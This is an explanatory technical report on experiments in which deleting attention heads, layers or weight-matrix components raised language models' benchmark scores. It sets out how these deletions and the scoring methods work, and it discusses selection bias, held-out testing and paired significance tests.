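# When deleting part of a language model raises its benchmark score

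## Parts of a model, ways to delete them, and ways to score the result

In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off at most three of the 576 attention heads in SmolLM3, a small language model, without any retraining. The model's accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic questions rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

With the chosen heads deleted, SmolLM3 gave 131 more correct answers on an arithmetic test, and none of the test questions had been used to choose the heads. But the score counted only whether each answer was right, so it can't show whether the model lost something else.

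Researchers delete parts of trained networks to find out what the parts do, or to make the networks smaller and faster. Deletion usually lowers performance or barely changes it. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reported that models of the time could lose a large percentage of their attention heads with little effect on performance. A gain is more surprising, because training adjusted every head to improve the model's predictions.

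### Heads, neurons and layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models, including SmolLM3, are transformers. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each part of the network adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the channel through which each layer's output reaches all later layers.

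Each layer has an attention block, which contains several heads, and a feed-forward block, which contains neurons (the literature calls this block an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). A head moves information from one position to another, and it does so in three steps:

- It multiplies the stream at the current and every earlier position by a matrix, which gives a "value" vector for each.
- It takes a weighted average of those vectors. The weights depend on how well the current position matches each of the others.
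- It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

Engineers normally write this as one large multiplication for all the heads in a layer. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals a sum of small multiplications, one per head. The heads in a layer therefore run in parallel and independently, so removing one doesn't change the others in that layer.

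A neuron works on a single position. It computes one number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as separate additions to one shared sum, but neurons are much smaller units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in models of two to four billion parameters, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. SmolLM3 has 36 layers of 16 heads, so three heads are about half a percent of its heads.

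After the last layer, $L$, the stream at a given position is

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta h_c^{(\ell)}$ is whatever component $c$ of layer $\ell$ adds. (The notation follows Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of ways to measure how unsure a language model is.) To delete a component, drop its term. The sum still has the right length, every later matrix still fits it, and the model still produces text. Networks without a residual stream do not tolerate this. If each layer's output is the only input to the next one, removing a layer's output leaves the next layer with nothing to work on.

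Dropping one term changes what every later component adds, sometimes by a lot, because those components take the altered stream as their input.

At the end, the model turns the stream into logits, one raw score per possible next token, and the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the stream to a standard size, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one row per token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also split each logit into a sum of contributions, one per component. Keng and Sun (2026) did this for a medical model in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. They note that the split includes only a component's direct contribution, not its influence on later layers.

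Some of these contributions are negative. If the correct token gets +3 from one component, +1 from another and −2 from a third, its logit is 2. Deleting the third component would raise the logit to 4, ignoring the rescaling and the knock-on effects. Whether the model's answer changes also depends on what the third component contributed to the rival tokens' logits. A negative contribution is not necessarily a defect. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information that earlier layers had added to the stream.

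### Ways to delete a part

Ablation switches a component off while the model runs. Something has to stand in for the missing output, and the two usual choices are zero and an average:

$$\Delta h_c \to 0 \;\;\text{(zero ablation)} \qquad\qquad \Delta h_c \to \overline{\Delta h_c} \;\;\text{(mean ablation)}$$

Nguyen and colleagues used zero ablation, at every token position.

Li and Subramani observe that zero is an arbitrary value as far as the model is concerned. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, and the weights of later layers have adapted to it. Zeroing the head removes that constant vector along with the little the head conveyed about the input. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some reference text, which keeps the constant and removes only the part that varied. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language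 Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive of the two because it is more likely to give later components inputs unlike anything they normally receive. Resample ablation, one of six types in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), substitutes the component's output on another, randomly drawn text. The choice of method can decide the result, because zeroing many components at once can raise a token's logit above its value in the intact model, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found.

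Pruning permanently removes a component, usually to save memory or time. Cutting a head out of the weights gives the same outputs as zero-ablating it, so the two differ in what remains on disk afterwards. Authors use these terms loosely. The "pruning" in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) happens at run time, while the "zero-ablation" in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) sets the weights themselves to zero. Checking whether the weights changed is safer than relying on the term a paper uses.

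It is also possible to remove part of a matrix and keep the component it belongs to. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece of the matrix's singular value decomposition maps one input direction, $v_i$, to one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Truncating the matrix to rank $r$ keeps the $r$ strongest pieces and discards the rest. This gives the closest rank-$r$ matrix to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. But a piece with a small $\sigma_i$ may still matter a lot for the few inputs that lie along $v_i$.

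Unlearning begins from content, with no particular component in view. The developer collects examples of the knowledge or behaviour to remove (the forget set) and ordinary examples to preserve (the retain set), then trains the model further. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, each $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on one set, and $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. The minus sign makes the model worse on the forget set. The change can end up anywhere in the network.

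| Method | Stored weights | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Unchanged | Stop replacing the output |
| Mean ablation | Unchanged | Stop replacing the output |
| Pruning | Component's weights gone | Put back a saved copy of them |
| Rank truncation | Weaker pieces of a matrix gone | Add the saved pieces back |
| Unlearning | Many weights shifted | Reload the original model |

Anyone who kept the original file can reverse all five, but someone who received only the altered model cannot exactly reverse any of the last three.

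### Ways to score an answer

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. With $n$ questions, correct answers $y_i$ and model answers $\hat y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for a match and zero otherwise. Accuracy ignores confidence: a correct answer at 51% probability counts the same as one at 99%. It also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so replacing an admission of ignorance with a guess can only raise the score.

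Log loss uses the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the question. Lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer costs 0.11, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. What log loss ignores is where the rest of the probability went. Take a multiple-choice question with five options and a model that puts 0.4 on the correct one. If the other four have 0.15 each, the model answers correctly. If one rival has 0.6, it answers wrongly. The log loss is 0.92 both times.

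Calibration asks whether confidence matches results. Among answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into $M$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

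$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in calibration. Keng and Sun used 1,495 questions about the meaning of medical terms to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a related model fine-tuned for medicine. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the medical model was clearly more overconfident. When it expressed high confidence, it was right less often than that confidence implied.

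ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As Liang and colleagues note, a model that always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the intact SmolLM3 had attached a confidence of 70.4% to every arithmetic answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the confidence scores would not have helped identify the 296 wrong answers. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a group also cancel out, and the result depends on the number of groups. Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires a ranking measure, such as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Liang and colleagues found 146 papers that tested uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them reported only ranking measures, without calibration.

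### Training loss and benchmark score

Most of a language model's training also minimises a log loss, in this case for predicting the next token, averaged over a very large and mixed body of text. Hugging Face first trained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and reasoning. An arithmetic benchmark covers only a narrow part of what such text contains, and uses a different scoring rule.

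To see why the two can disagree about a component, split the training loss by type of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the mixture and $\mathcal{L}_k$ the loss on that type. At a minimum of $\mathcal{L}$, the slopes of the separate losses, weighted by their shares, add up to zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = 0$$

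The individual slopes don't have to be zero, so even a perfectly trained model can generally be changed in some way that makes it better at arithmetic and worse on other text. Deleting a head is a much bigger change than a slope describes, but the same reasoning applies.

Some invented numbers show how deleting a head can greatly improve arithmetic while doing little average damage elsewhere. Suppose one token in a thousand is arithmetic, and a head adds 0.5 to the log loss on those tokens but takes 0.001 off the loss on all others. Averaged over all tokens, the head raises the loss by 0.0005 and lowers it by almost 0.001, so the training loss is lower with it than without it. Deleting the head could raise the probability of a correct digit from 50% to 82%. The loss on other tokens would rise by 0.001 on average, far too little to notice in a handful of sample answers. That damage might be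 spread evenly, or it might fall almost entirely on one rare kind of text where the head did something important.

Real training also stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so a deletion might lower the loss on the full mixture as well. That would be an improvement by the standard of the original training, and we can look for it directly by measuring log loss on varied text before and after the deletion. However, this check could miss some damage. After the 11.2 trillion tokens, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on a further 140 billion tokens of reasoning, then on example answers, and then on preferences between answers. A head could matter mainly for behaviour that those later stages produced, and deleting it might hardly change the log loss on ordinary web text.

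## Experiments in which deletion raised a score

### Single heads in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads to find out how many a transformer needs, and found that removing a few of them improved its performance. Their main model translated English into French, with an encoder to process the English sentence and a decoder to produce the French one. They zeroed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time and scored the model's translations of newstest2013, a standard set of news sentences. The score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

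The intact translation model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest gain was 0.24 points, too small for a reader of the translations to notice. Some removals also raised accuracy in BERT, an early Google language model that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

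These gains came from trying every head on a single test set. In a related experiment, however, Michel and colleagues chose heads on one dataset and tested them on another. They kept one of the 16 heads in a layer and removed the other 15. In the first layer that passes information from the encoder to the decoder, keeping the best head raised BLEU by 0.24 on newstest2013, the set used to choose it. The same head raised BLEU by 0.02 on newstest2014.

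They also repeated the single-head removals on a second test set for each model, using noisy text for the translation model and sentence pairs from unfamiliar kinds of writing for BERT. The effects of removing each head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. The effects therefore carried over fairly well to new text, but the second set always tested the same task as the first.

### A different head for each question

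In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed attention heads one at a time in four layers (the first, the last, and layers 5 and 15) of each of four models. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and two were specialised in mathematics. Every altered model then answered MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in seven subjects.

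Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the smallest of the four, solved 63% of the counting and probability problems when intact and 79% with head 0 of layer 15 removed. Scores in this subject move in steps of about 2.6 points, which suggests that there were 38 problems and that the gain was about six of them. Some other removals lowered scores sharply. For example, the model's algebra score fell from 91% to 6% without head 3 of the first layer.

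Removing part of a model can raise its score in one subject and lower it in another, even within mathematics. Removing head 9 of layer 21 raised the score in counting and probability from 63% to 82%, and in geometry from 49% to 54%. But the score in precalculus fell from 66% to 59%, and scores in three other subjects fell by a point or two.

That pattern suggests choosing the head to fit the question, and the authors built a method called SPRINT to do it. SPRINT gives each head $j$ a vector $v_j$ and converts each question $i$ into a vector $q_i$. Training moves a question close to the heads whose removal lets the model answer it correctly. If $\mathcal{M}_i^{+}$ is the set of those heads, training minimises

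$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{M}_i^{+}}e^{-\lVert q_i-v_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lVert q_i-v_j\rVert^2}}$$

where the lower sum runs over all the candidate heads. A second term pushes apart the vectors of heads whose removal gives the same results on the same questions. For a new question, SPRINT finds the $N$ nearest heads and generates $N$ answers, each with a different one of those heads removed.

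The authors trained SPRINT on 1,500 questions, and the candidates for deletion were the heads in five layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tested it on MATH500 and on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A question counted as solved if any of the $N$ answers was correct. SPRINT beat repeated sampling from the intact model at nearly every $N$, and its lead was largest when $N$ was four or less.

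This measure depends on already knowing which of the $N$ answers is right, and it favors variety. A group of slightly damaged models that fail on different questions can beat several similar attempts by one better model. Variety doesn't matter when $N$ is 1, but that comparison is flawed too, because SPRINT always took the most likely next token while the intact model drew its tokens at random, which can lower accuracy by itself.

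### Up to three heads, chosen from the whole model

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, whose arithmetic result with SmolLM3 opened this report, ran the most careful search for harmful heads. For a given model and task, they looked for one, two or three heads whose removal raises accuracy, without assuming anything about what the heads do.

They searched every head in three models of about three billion parameters: 576 heads in SmolLM3, 576 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 672 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. There were four tasks:

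- Arithmetic: short calculations.
- BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.
- MBPP: writing short Python programs.

A model with 576 heads has about 32 million possible sets of three, far too many to test. The authors therefore searched in two stages, using a discovery set of 2,000 questions (374 for MBPP):

1. Zero each head by itself, measure accuracy, and keep the ten heads whose removal helped most.
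2. Test all 45 pairs and all 120 triples from those ten. Select the best set, counting the single heads too.

If two sets gave the same gain, the search picked the one whose removal turned fewer of the intact model's correct answers into wrong ones. The authors then fixed the chosen set and tested its removal on separate questions: 1,000 for arithmetic, 3,270 for BoolQ, 10,042 for HellaSwag and 500 for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the removal, with the gain in percentage points.

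| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.40 → 83.50 (+13.10) | 89.50 → 90.90 (+1.40) | 68.00 → 74.30 (+6.30) |
| BoolQ | 82.57 → 84.92 (+2.35) | 80.21 → 82.35 (+2.14) | 78.72 → 81.25 (+2.54) |
| HellaSwag | 75.75 → 77.05 (+1.29) | 75.02 → 76.66 (+1.63) | 71.64 → 73.78 (+2.14) |
| MBPP | 50.40 → 52.00 (+1.60) | 60.40 → 62.20 (+1.80) | 47.80 → 53.00 (+5.20) |

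Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, but the well-known 13-point gain is not typical. Nine of the gains are below three points, and SmolLM3's gain on MBPP amounts to eight programs out of 500. Gains this small may or may not exceed chance. The gains vary partly because some models had less room to improve. Qwen2.5 already got 89.5% of the arithmetic right, so it could not have gained 13 points. Even so, deletion removed 44% of SmolLM3's errors and only 13% of Qwen2.5's.

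SmolLM3 can also write out its reasoning before it answers, but that mode was off in this experiment. With it on, the intact model might have closed some of the gap by working through the sums.

The authors acknowledge that their search would miss a pair of heads that helps only as a pair, because each head must first do well alone. They also acknowledge that they did not establish whether another sample of discovery questions would have led to the same heads. They prove that, in a very simplified model, training can produce a head that helps one task and hurts another, but they do not claim that this explains the gains in the table.

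The researchers tested each altered model only on the task they had used to choose which heads to delete. They had test sets ready for all four tasks, and testing all twelve altered models on the other three would have taken 36 more runs. The search had already taken at least 741 runs on the discovery set for each pair of model and task. Without the 36 additional test runs, we don't know whether the SmolLM3 that was better at arithmetic was also worse at answering questions about a passage.

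### Larger numbers of heads

Deleting many more heads can also help, up to a point. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each head raises or lowers a prediction. Zeroing a few heads from either end of the ranking gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions of the token at the end of a line. On another task, predicting string literals (quoted text in code), the largest gain was 112 correct predictions, in a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller models collapsed when between 100 and 400 heads were zeroed, depending on the task, the model and which end of the ranking the heads came from. The paper suggests that the early gains occur because circuits inside the model compete, and removing a few heads resolves the competition.

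*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* describes a much larger removal with a more convincing kind of gain. Removing about 61% of GPT-2-XL's attention heads lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average log loss per token, so lower is better. Two Pythia models also improved, but by less (7.56 to 7.32, and 6.90 to 6.73). Removing a similar share of heads at random severely damaged the models, so the choice of heads mattered.

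A model can't improve its perplexity merely by putting its answers in the right format, so this result is harder to dismiss than a gain in accuracy. But Wikipedia text had also guided the choice of heads, and a model that loses most of its heads and improves on Wikipedia may have become worse at code or conversation. The experiment measured one other behaviour, the recitation of training data, which it was meant to stop. In one test, the number of passages that GPT-2-XL reproduced word for word fell from 5,590 to 315. This helps if the passages are private, but not if someone wants an exact quotation.

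### Whole layers

Removing a layer takes out all of its heads and its feed-forward block, so the residual stream goes straight from the layer before to the layer after. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied the model's final output matrix to the stream after each layer, as if the model had ended there. On many tasks, some intermediate layer gave more accurate answers than the last one, which gave them reason to think that removing layers might help.

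Their method, TALE, deletes layers one by one:

1. Measure the intact model's accuracy on a validation set for the task. The authors used 500 to 1,500 questions.
2. Delete one layer, measure accuracy, and put the layer back. Do this for every layer.
3. Permanently delete the layer whose absence gave the highest accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened model, until every possible deletion would take accuracy more than 8% below the intact model's.
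5. Look back over the series of shortened models and take the most accurate one.

The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deletion. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the first round takes 32 measurements and the second takes 31. A full search took one to three hours on a single graphics processor.

The best-known result comes from GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems with more than five premises each. Deleting only layer 3 raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 39% to 59%. The search for a layer to delete led to layer 3 whether it used 200, 500 or 1,000 validation questions.

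Naim and colleagues scored their models in two ways. In the first, which they call Decoder Eval, the model writes an answer in a required format and a program extracts it. The second is LM-Eval, a widely used testing framework. On multiple-choice tests, it compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and takes the highest, so the model doesn't have to write anything. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on tests that appear under both, with the number of deleted layers in brackets:

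| Test | Decoder Eval | LM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Hard version under Decoder Eval) | 39.0 → 59.0 (1) | 43.0 → 58.5 (2) |
| BoolQ | 85.4 → 85.9 (3) | 82.4 → 87.6 (3) |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9 → 73.8 (3) | 77.2 → 81.6 (6) |
| Winogrande | 53.8 → 54.1 (4) | 75.9 → 78.9 (4) |

Accuracy rose under both methods, so the gains don't depend on one scoring program. The gains on the three multiple-choice tests were larger under LM-Eval. But the choice of scoring method often changed accuracy more than the deletion did. Winogrande asks which of two words fits a sentence, so guessing would get about 50%. The intact model scored 53.8% when it had to write its answer and 75.9% when the tester compared probabilities, a larger difference than any deletion in the table makes.

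There are also reasons to be cautious about the GSM8K-Hard result. When the authors divided the questions into validation and test sets differently, they reported a rise from 15.1% to 37.1%. The gain is about the same as before, but the intact model's score is 24 points lower, and a different sample of questions seems unlikely to account for all of that. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt helped the intact model as much as removing layer 3 had, raising its score to 60.7%, and no deletion improved on that.

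Some gains remained when the prompt included worked examples. Deletion still raised Llama's score from 44% to 49% on MATH500, and from 70% to 83.6% on questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Removing two layers also raised the score of a version of Llama fine-tuned on GSM8K, from 42.7% to 50.9%.

Lucie 7B, a model developed with a focus on French, had the largest gain in the study. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, rose from 13% to 54% after it lost eight layers. The increase probably does not reflect a gain in knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, and a model that scores 13% is often failing to give a usable answer.

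To investigate why a layer might do harm, the TALE paper estimated how much information the stream holds about the correct answer after each layer. The estimate drops sharply at several layers, some of which TALE removed. Removing all the layers with sharp drops led to very poor performance, so a drop is not enough to identify a harmful layer. In a separate experiment, a transformer trained from scratch to fit straight-line functions from examples also had some layers that made its predictions worse. Conflict between tasks can't explain this result, because the model was trained on only one task.

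Evidence on how deletion affects other abilities is limited. The researchers deleted from Llama all the layers that TALE had marked as removable for at least 75% of the tasks in a group. They chose these layers using the shortest models that still matched the intact one, not the most accurate models. Although separate searches had marked the layers as removable, deleting them together lowered scores on four of six tests, including from 72.2% to 64.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 75.2% to 67.2% on BIG-Bench. The researchers also measured perplexity on two sets of ordinary text after deleting about a tenth of the layers. It rose slightly in Llama, from 24.6 to 24.9 on one set and from 28.1 to 28.9 on the other, and fell by several points in Lucie.

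### Slices of a weight matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, removed most of a single weight matrix while keeping every head, neuron and layer. Their method, LASER, has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the matrix's rank to keep. It reduces the matrix to the chosen rank by discarding the components of its singular value decomposition with the smallest singular values.

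In early trials on one model, the authors saw little benefit from truncating attention matrices and large benefits from truncating feed-forward matrices in later layers. They therefore limited the main search to the two feed-forward matrices in each layer and tried keeping seven fractions of the rank, from 90% down to 1%. This gives 392 candidates for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They picked the candidate with the highest accuracy on 20% of each dataset and reported results on the other 80%.

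Across three models and eight datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases. In one of the others it stayed the same, and in one it fell by 0.1 points. These are the largest gains on three of the datasets:

- Deciding from a short biography whether the person is male or female: GPT-J rose from 70.9% to 97.5%.
- Deciding whether one statement about people's beliefs follows from another: Llama 2 rose from 44.8% to 63.4%.
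- Completing facts from the CounterFact dataset, such as a person's mother tongue: GPT-J rose from 13.1% to 24.0%.

In all three cases, the winning candidate kept only 1% of the matrix's rank.

The paper explains the gains as a kind of noise removal, based on evidence from GPT-J on CounterFact. When the intact model got a question wrong that the truncated model got right, it had often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the weak pieces of the matrix kept, the model gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. The paper's hypothesis is that the strong and weak pieces favour different answers, and that combining them can produce a common word instead. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data, which is consistent with the model having learned those facts only weakly.

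This explanation is plausible for CounterFact, but it can't account for the largest gain, which was on the biographies. That test compared only the probabilities of "male" and "female", so a common word could never be chosen as the answer. Removing the weak pieces also wasn't the only deletion that helped. Setting the smallest individual weights in the matrix to zero improved GPT-J on CounterFact too. Even removing the layer completely was sometimes better than leaving the matrix intact, although truncating the matrix was better still.

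LASER is unusual in reporting log loss next to accuracy. In six of the 22 cases where accuracy rose, log loss got worse. In one of them, GPT-J on the biographies, accuracy rose by 26.6 points while log loss went from 3.86 to 4.20. This means the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 2.1% to about 1.5%. (Both are low because the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary.) After the truncation, the model ranked the correct word above the alternative more often but gave it less probability on average. Anyone who used the model's probabilities, and not just its choice between the two words, would have been slightly worse off.

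Sharma and colleagues also checked GPT-J on text like its original training data. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when they truncated the input matrix of a feed-forward block, and to 4.9 when they truncated the output matrix. The first rise adds about 0.04 to the log loss per token. They suggested that rescaling the model's probabilities might repair the damage, but said they did not yet understand what the rise meant. The truncated model was more consistent, however, when they reworded questions it had already answered correctly.

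Later work has done more to extend the method than to explain it. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to weights arranged as tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions, and again describes the effect as noise removal. In experiments with TALE, as with LASER, the best place to delete depended on the task. Tests of knowledge mostly benefited from removing later layers, in line with the LASER results, but mathematics benefited from removing early or middle ones. This is indirect evidence against the idea that later layers simply collect noise, because removing them should then have been the best choice for mathematics too.

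### What else the experimenters measured

For each main kind of removal, the table lists one prominent gain and what the experimenters checked besides the score they were trying to raise.

| Removed | Gain | Chosen and tested on separate questions? | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder head, translation model | 36.05 → 36.29 BLEU | No | Same task on noisier text |
| One head, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63% → 82%, counting and probability | No | Six other mathematics subjects |
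| Up to three heads, SmolLM3 | 70.4% → 83.5%, arithmetic | Yes | None |
| One layer, Llama 3.1 8B | 39% → 59%, GSM8K-Hard | Yes | For other sets of deleted layers: perplexity and several other tests |
| 99% of one matrix's rank, GPT-J | 70.9% → 97.5%, male or female | Yes | Log loss; for CounterFact, also perplexity and reworded questions |

In every row, the experimenters either chose which part to delete by its effect on one task or looked afterwards for the best result on one task. When they also measured something else, they found at least some losses, in precalculus, common-sense questions or log loss. The search for up to three heads is the cleanest experiment, but it is also the only one in which they measured nothing else.

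None of the five studies in the table reported calibration. LASER's log loss is the closest measure, but it combines calibration with accuracy, so it can't show whether a model's confidence still matched its results. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines calibration after the removal of attention layers, but those removals mostly lowered accuracy slightly, so they are not cases of removing a part that hurt the model's performance.

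The studies didn't report how often their models declined to answer, either. In several multiple-choice tests, Naim and colleagues ruled out declining by telling the model to reply with only a single letter. If one of the deleted layers had helped Llama recognise questions it couldn't answer, those tests couldn't have detected the loss.

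## Gains produced by chance, selection or answer format

### Why the best of many deletions looks good

Suppose that none of SmolLM3's 576 heads has any real effect on a test. A researcher deletes each head in turn, scores the model on 2,000 questions, and puts the head back. Each deletion still disturbs the computation a little, so the model's answer changes on some questions where two answers were nearly tied. Suppose each deletion changes the results on 100 questions, or 5%, and each change is equally likely to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

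The net change is then the sum of 100 coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. Its average is zero and its variance is 100, so its standard deviation is 10 questions, or 0.5 points of accuracy. But the researcher reports the best of 576 heads, and the largest of 576 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. By luck alone, the best head should therefore appear to gain about 31 questions, or 1.5 points, and about 15 heads should appear to gain a full point or more.

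More generally, if each deletion flips a share $f$ of $n$ questions and the researcher tries $N$ deletions,

$$\text{expected best gain} \approx e_N\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

where $e_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws. It is 1.5 for 10 deletions, 2.5 for 100, 3.1 for 576 and 3.2 for 1,000. After the first hundred or so, trying more deletions makes little difference, but using fewer questions makes a lot. Nguyen and colleagues had only 374 programming problems for choosing heads on MBPP. At the same 5% flip rate, the best of 576 useless heads would appear to gain about 3.6 points there.

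The search then combined the best heads into pairs and triples. If the answer flips from separate deletions added up, deleting the three luckiest useless heads together would appear to raise the score by about 4 points on 2,000 questions.

Real deletions are not independent, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. Flips concentrate on borderline questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a test of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its choice of words. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same all ten times. Two deletions that flip many of the same questions tend to have similar net changes, so 576 deletions offer fewer than 576 independent chances of a lucky gain. If the net changes had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best gain in the example would fall from 1.5 points to about 1.1.

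### What held-out questions remove

The remedy is to choose the head on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. Any gain due to chance depends on the particular questions in the first set, so on new questions from the same source the head's expected gain equals its real effect, which is zero in the example. In the 2019 translation experiment, nearly all of the gain from keeping only the best head in one layer disappeared on the next year's test set.

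Testing on held-out data removes the selection bias but leaves ordinary noise. If a useless deletion flips 5% of 1,000 test answers between right and wrong, the change in accuracy still has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The selection bias also returns if a researcher tries 50 deletions on the held-out set and reports the best.

All twelve held-out scores rose in the search by Nguyen and colleagues. If none of the deletions had a real effect, the chance of all twelve rising would be about 1 in 4,096. The exact figure is uncertain because the three models answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the results as a whole, but it could account for some of the smaller gains.

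Very small tests are a separate problem, because a few answers can change the score by many points. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, separately zeroed three groups of attention heads in a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on AIME'24, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The intact model scored 40.0%. It scored 53.3% without a group of heads linked to reasoning, 53.3% without a group linked to the model it was built from, and 50.0% without a group linked to trivia questions. These gains of 10 to 13.3 points amount to three or four problems.

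Even if only four problems flipped, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight by chance. The model also drew its words at random, so running it again could have changed its score. All three gains are measured against the same intact score, so they are not independent evidence. If the intact model had an unlucky run, deleting almost anything would have appeared to help. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads may confuse the model, but 30 problems are too few to support that conclusion.

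### A paired test on the flips

The intact and altered models answer the same questions, so we can compare them question by question. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Intact model wrong | Intact model right |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered model wrong** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Altered model right** | $c$ | $d$ |

The gain is $(c-b)/n$. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on it. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test that uses only the flips, $b$ and $c$. If the deletion has no real effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so $c$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. For large numbers of flips,

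$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is close to a standard normal variable, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. For small numbers, the coin-toss probabilities can be worked out exactly.

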